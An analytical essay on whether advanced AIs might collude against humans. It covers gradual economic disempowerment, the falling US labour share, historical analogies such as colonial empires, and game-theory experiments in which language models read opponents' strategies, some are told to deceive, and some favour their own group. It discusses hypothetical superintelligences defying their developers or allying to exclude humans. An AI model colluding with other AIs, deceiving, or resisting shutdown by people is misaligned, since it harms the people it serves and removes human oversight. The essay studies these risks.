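Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of goods, of which workers receive 60. If the economy grows tenfold and the workers' share falls to 10%, they receive 100 units, which makes them two-thirds richer but gives them much less say in what the economy produces. This is relative disempowerment, and it could easily be mistaken for prosperity. Now suppose AI companies want so much land and energy that food triples in price relative to other goods. The workers' 100 units now buy only as much food as 33 did before. If this went far enough, people in a very rich economy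 would be unable to meet their basic needs, which is absolute disempowerment.

The economist Tyler Cowen called this one of the smarter arguments he had seen, but was far from convinced. In *Gradual Empowerment?*, on the blog Marginal Revolution, he asked when humans had ever been in control. He wrote that any individual has almost no power against a united society, yet societies rarely unite to exploit lone individuals who have committed no crime. He saw no reason to expect AIs in China and America to collude against humans, and he thought that cheap copies of AI models would keep ownership widely spread. He considered "checks and balances forever" much more likely.

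In Kulveit and colleagues' account, companies and governments replace people for separate reasons, each of which seems sensible at the time. This doesn't require collusion, so Cowen's point about collusion is a fair reply to item 34 but doesn't answer their argument. Lone individuals are safe partly because the police officers, judges and voters around them are people with similar interests. Cowen's point about ownership is more relevant, because people who own AIs would still have an income after losing their jobs.

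### Who would receive the income

Rising wages would be weak evidence that human labour will always be needed. Kulveit and colleagues describe a simplified model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which machines take over all tasks within a fixed time. Wages rise at first because cheap machine work makes the tasks that still need people more valuable. They then collapse before the last tasks are automated, because too many people compete for too few tasks.

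Labour's share of income may be a better indicator. In the United States, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). This puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of that income.

Phillips (2026) reported in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* that a different measure, which covers businesses outside farming, fell from 66.2% at the end of 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026. By the second quarter it was 52.8%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The measures differ in what they count as income and in how they divide the earnings of the self-employed between labour and capital, so the gap between 52.8% and 49.6% does not show a fall. Kulveit and colleagues, using yet another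 source, described labour's share as remarkably stable for over a century, which is harder to defend now.

AI is probably not the main cause of the fall in workers' share of US income so far. In *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline* (2026), Vaishali Garga and Giovanni Olivei of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston found that the share fell sharply from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s, long before modern AI, and began falling again after the pandemic. They concluded that technology had contributed to the recent fall, and found less evidence that companies' market power had grown for other reasons. In an interview for Roytburg's *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (2026), the economist Gregory Daco attributed recent productivity gains largely to older kinds of automation, cost-cutting and investment, but thought labour's share could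 fall well below 50%.

Paul Krugman, another economist, expects AI to reduce it further even without mass unemployment. In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (2026), he argues that data centres absorb money that would otherwise have gone into factories and offices, which employ far more people per dollar invested. Wages would then grow more slowly and might fall.

Krugman adds that the owners of capital are far from a single class, which is a problem for anyone who relies on ownership to replace wages. Capital is spread much more unevenly than wages, so if labour's share of income fell to zero, most people could have very little even if humans owned every AI.

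### Whether one-to-one alignment is enough

Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual AIs with their designers' intentions will not be enough. Christiano thought good one-to-one alignment would basically prevent the disasters in Critch's stories, and Shulman thought it would eliminate most of the risk.

They are partly talking about different dangers. Owners and political leaders need air, water and food. If their AIs were honest and did what they wanted, the AIs would warn them that a race was making the Earth uninhabitable, and they would have a motive to stop it. Shulman's argument is therefore fairly strong against accidental extinction, unless the people in charge care more about power than survival or cannot reach a bargain in time.

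One-to-one alignment is much less reassuring for someone who has no job and owns no shares. An AI that serves its owner well may help the owner replace that person's labour, and an AI that serves a government well may help it ignore that person's vote. Owners and governments would still decide what happens to that person. People who depend on wages have the best chance of influencing that decision while employers and governments still need them.

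## Historical comparisons and experiments with language models

Nobody has watched superintelligences bargain, so people on both sides of the argument look to history for cases where strong groups that distrusted each other had to deal with a weaker one. Researchers have also begun to test how language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, treat each other and people.

### Rival empires

People who expect AIs to leave humans out often point to the European empires. These powers had fought each other for centuries, yet in 1884 and 1885 they met in Berlin and agreed on rules for claiming African land. No Africans took part. In 1900, eight rival powers sent troops to China to put down the Boxer Rebellion, an uprising against foreigners. By 1918, all eight had fought in the First World War, two of them against the other six.

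An online essay, *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, attributes such episodes to how often the parties communicate. In its example, a tribe meets two industrial nations that hate each other much more than they dislike the tribe. The tribe offers to lead one nation to valuable resources and help it trap its rival, in return for protection. The offer is good and asks for little in return, but the two nations' envoys meet each other far more often than either meets the tribe. One side hints at the offer to gain an advantage in another negotiation, the rival works out what is going on and makes a better offer, and the two nations cheat the tribe together.

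This explanation requires much less than item 34 does. The AIs wouldn't have to prove anything about each other's code, because talking faster and understanding each other better would be enough. It also leaves humans more room to respond, since people with a trustworthy AI negotiator could keep up with the talks.

A commenter objected that colonisers mostly fought each other, while local peoples allied with one side or another. Some of these peoples did much better than others, and the commenter thought the Cherokee fared better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock partly because of the allies they chose. Siam, now Thailand, stayed independent between British and French colonies partly because each empire preferred a buffer to a shared border, though Siam lost a lot of territory to both.

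The later history of the Cherokee counts against the communication theory. They had a written constitution, a newspaper and lawyers, and in 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their land. The United States still forced most of them off it within a few years. The Cherokee could communicate very well, but by then Britain, France and Spain had given up their claims in the region, so they had no rival power to turn to. Rivalry between strong powers may well protect weaker groups, but only for as long as the rivalry continues.

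The colonial comparison may understate the risk to humans. Empires usually wanted workers, taxpayers and customers, so they had a reason to keep conquered people alive, and those people could eventually learn to use the same weapons and laws. Humans might have nothing to sell to superintelligences and no way to catch up. The comparison may also overstate the risk, because developers try to train AIs to care about humans, though unreliably, while nobody trained the colonisers to care about the people they met.

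*Playing Against the Machine* (2026) suggests that a little communication can greatly increase people's cooperation with an AI. People played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with an AI partner, and they cooperated 49% of the time without communication and 84% of the time after a single exchange of messages. Chatting before every round added less than one percentage point. If this holds more widely, humans may not need to talk to AIs as much as AIs talk to each other. But the AI had no third party to make a deal with, and a deal of that kind was the tribe's problem. When players could chat before every round, their most common strategy against the AI was to cooperate whatever it did, while people facing another human usually copied the other player's last move. PrudentBot, the program that defects against unconditional cooperators, would have exploited the people who always cooperated.

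### Cats, the Amish and wartime allies

Peter McCluskey, a blogger who weighed *Gaming the Future* against Yudkowsky's list, looked for weaker groups that do fairly well among stronger ones. He considered cats, which have trained people to feed them, stroke them and often pay for their medical care. But people also cooperate to have cats spayed, and cats cannot influence that decision.

The Amish, a Christian group in North America who avoid much modern technology, pay doctors lower fees because they can promise not to sue. Doctors can trust this promise without reading anyone's mind, because they can see that an Amish community expels members who start lawsuits. Humans might win the trust of AIs in a similar way. Still, the Amish keep their groups small and have almost no professional leaders, which makes it hard for them to resist changes in the society around them. They are thriving in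 North America but could not keep their culture going in Europe, and McCluskey considers their position fairly tenuous.

One reader made the strong objection that the Amish are as intelligent as their neighbours, so their success is weak evidence about living with something far more intelligent. The same reader accepted that cats live with people, who are much more intelligent, but asked why anyone should expect humans to be like cats rather than foxes or dodos. Cats do well because many people are fond of them, without having to take part in any human agreement. This makes them a reasonable precedent for living with AIs that care a little about people, but not with AIs that don't care at all. People also spay cats, which suggests that humans might not like how even AIs that care a little would treat them.

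McCluskey expected the truth to lie between Yudkowsky's view and the Foresight book's. He thought AIs would cooperate better with each other than with humans, because negotiations that people now avoid as too slow could take them seconds, and because they could exchange ideas in a richer form than words. He also doubted that a rule of voluntary dealing would settle every conflict. For example, computers give off heat, and enough of them could make the Earth too hot for people without any AI attacking anyone. He concluded that checks and balances among AIs would leave humans in a precarious position at best. He wanted to add Drexler's measures against collusion, and gave them a 50% chance of providing enough time to find something more stable with superintelligent advice.

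The commenter who disputed the colonial story compared a coalition of partly aligned AIs to the Allies in the Second World War, who united around democracy. Germany and Japan had little in common except their enemies, and the commenter thought they would have turned on each other if they had won.

This comparison gives too little weight to the Soviet Union, which did most of the fighting against Germany. Stalin shared few values with Britain or the United States, and the alliance broke down soon after the victory. The war therefore shows that powers with very different aims can cooperate while they fear a common enemy more than each other. Such cooperation would help humans if most AIs feared one especially dangerous AI, but would hurt humans if the AIs' greatest fear was being shut down by them.

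### Whether AIs can read each other's strategies

In 2013, programmers held a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which each program received its opponent's source code. According to Glass (2026) in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, reading the code was so difficult that the top three programs ignored it and played at random.

Language models are much better at this. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed 12 models the code of 239 programs written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and disguised the strategies' names. It was still right 84% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it was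 probably following the logic rather than guessing from the names.

An AI would need to know more than this before trusting another to keep a valuable agreement. A program that treats an opponent that always cooperates well may treat other opponents badly, and o4-mini still misjudged about one in six disguised programs. Newer models would probably score higher, but the programs were far easier to read than the models themselves, so even a perfect score would not show that one AI can read another.

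Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had an open model, Kimi-K2, write programs for both players in a series of games. Before writing a new program, each player could read the one its opponent had just used. The researchers told some players to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive whenever it helped. The deceivers tried to mislead their opponents but gained little by it. The cooperative players lost some points to the other two types, but not many.

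The researchers then simulated a population in which the more successful types became more common. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative type or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix. In the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can pick up coins at each other's expense, the type that only maximised its own score took over. Cooperation that survives in one simple game may therefore fail in another.

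The programs read their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards, when they mainly responded to how the opponent had behaved. This is mildly encouraging, because people have no code to show but can build up a record of good behaviour. But Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested only two players at a time, so they could not check the prediction in item 34 that two AIs would join forces against a third player. They suggest larger games as a next step.

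Glass wrote nine strategies in ordinary English instead of code. In each encounter, one strategy controlled a sum of money and could either split it equally or keep it all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read both strategies and decided what the one in control would do. Every strategy met every other in both roles. Two other models repeated the 81 decisions and agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 and 78 of them.

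A strategy called Mirror, which shares with anyone who would share with it, won by less than 0.1%. The runner-up, Cooperation Coalition, shares with cooperators but takes everything from those who are generous to everyone, on the grounds that they help selfish players survive. Chivalry came third. It treats each player as that player would treat someone who always shares, so it punishes anyone who exploits the generous. A strategy that always shared came eighth, and one that always took everything came last.

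Glass also simulated a population in which successful strategies spread. When success strongly affected which strategies spread, the strategy that always shares almost disappeared in about 80% of random starting mixes. It survived in the other 20%, where Chivalry was common enough to protect it. Humans who trusted every AI would be in much the same position, and would need some AIs to protect them by being willing to punish others on their behalf.

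Two features of the game favour cooperation. First, every strategy spends half its time at the other player's mercy, which puts selfish strategies at a disadvantage. A superintelligence might never be at a human's mercy. Second, Glass assumed that each extra dollar is worth less than the one before, so that half of the $60 is worth about 84% as much as the whole. If value were proportional to quantity, sharing would create no overall gain. In that case, Glass found, the strategy that always takes everything holds a quarter of the population. An AI that wanted as much of the universe as possible might value resources this way.

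Glass cites Tewolde and colleagues (2026), who found that models that reason better defect more readily in games played only once. He suggests such models might cooperate if they could read the other player's strategy. His tournament doesn't test this, because the models that judged it carried out assigned strategies rather than choosing their own.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports how 25 leading models from seven developers played 38 games. As models became more capable, they competed in more similar ways, but their willingness to cooperate still varied between developers and between generations. This fits Yudkowsky's concession that the outcome depends on which AIs people build. However, none of these models is a superintelligence, and a superintelligence that could safely defy its developers might not keep the habits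 they gave it.

### Whether AIs favour other AIs

The deal in item 34 requires only self-interest. But if AIs also preferred dealing with AIs, humans would find it harder to join any agreement, and companies run by AIs might pass over human suppliers that were just as good.

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, found early evidence of such a preference. They took advertisements for 109 products, the abstracts of 100 scientific papers and the plot summaries of 250 films, all written by people, and had language models write alternatives. They then asked models to choose between the two products, papers or films on offer, and put the same choice to human judges. When GPT-4 had written the alternatives, the models and the people chose the AI-written version this often:

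| | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Product advertisements | 89% | 36% |
| Paper abstracts | 78% | 61% |
| Film summaries | 70% | 58% |

The gap for products was very large, but the study used only 13 human judges, and developers have since replaced all the models with better ones. The gap for films disappeared when GPT-3.5 wrote the summaries. Some models tended to pick whichever item came first, so the researchers showed each pair in both orders.

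Nobody told the models who had written what. In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) accepted that the models might simply have liked a style typical of AI writing, and that this affected how they judged the product. They argued that this would hurt human sellers just the same, and agreed that the work needed more human judges. If style is the cause, though, a seller can avoid the penalty by having a chatbot rewrite the advertisement, which costs money but doesn't shut humans out of the market. Choosing an advertisement is also very different from negotiating, since the models had nothing to gain or lose and made no promises.

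In later experiments, researchers told models directly whether they were dealing with AIs or humans. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, asked 12 open models questions with a single right answer, after showing them seven other participants all giving the same wrong answer. With no information about the seven, the models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. This rose to 17.4% when the researchers said the seven were AIs. When they said the seven were human, it was 11.8%, too close to 13.3% to count as a real difference.

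The models trusted AIs slightly more than usual, but they didn't clearly trust humans less. Meaningless team colours made a bigger difference: the models followed a wrong majority 16.4% of the time when it shared their colour and only 4.2% when it didn't. Asking the models to reason step by step roughly halved the error rate when the participants were unidentified, to 6.7%, and left no significant difference between AI and human majorities. A superintelligence would presumably reason before making an important agreement, so this kind of bias seems unlikely to affect it much.

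In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) put 64 AI agents into groups and had each agent choose one of 13 ways to award points to two recipients. Option 7 was neutral, and lower numbers favoured the agent's own group. When the other group also consisted of AIs, the average choice ranged from 2.8 to 4.7, depending on how much the other group lost for each point the agent's own group gained. When the researchers told the agents that the other group was human, the averages rose to between 6.7 and 7.0, at or near neutral.

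The agents treated humans more fairly than they treated rival AIs, which is nearly the opposite of what item 34 suggests. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a norm of treating humans well that the models had learned, which applies only when an agent recognises that it is dealing with a human. But the agents were dividing points between others and gave up nothing themselves, so being fair to humans was easy.

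Language model agents can favour their own group much less when doing so means giving up something themselves. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, put eight agents at a time into two groups with arbitrary names and tested 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models. When asked to split ten points between a member of each group, most of the OpenAI models strongly favoured their own, typically by about six points. When an agent could also keep points for itself, the gap fell to about two points. Chen found that in every earlier published study of this kind, the agents gave up nothing by favouring their group, so those studies probably exaggerate how much group labels matter.

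The agents were influenced more by what they had seen others do. After ten rounds in which members of each group had favoured their own, most models did the same, even when they lost points by doing so. When Chen replaced the real history with an invented one in which everyone shared equally, the favouritism almost disappeared. When the invented history showed an agent's own group favouring the other group, all 15 OpenAI models favoured the other group too. The 11 stronger ones also preferred an outsider who had been generous to them over a stingy member of their own group.

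These groups were arbitrary, and none included humans. If models treat people the same way, a person with a good record could do well among AIs despite being an outsider, but a habit of excluding humans could also spread from one AI to the next. The newest models may also pick up such habits. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both split points almost exactly evenly when they played with copies of themselves. But when given an invented history in which each group had favoured its own members, Opus 5.5 favoured its own group by less than one point out of ten, and GPT-6 Astra by more than five.
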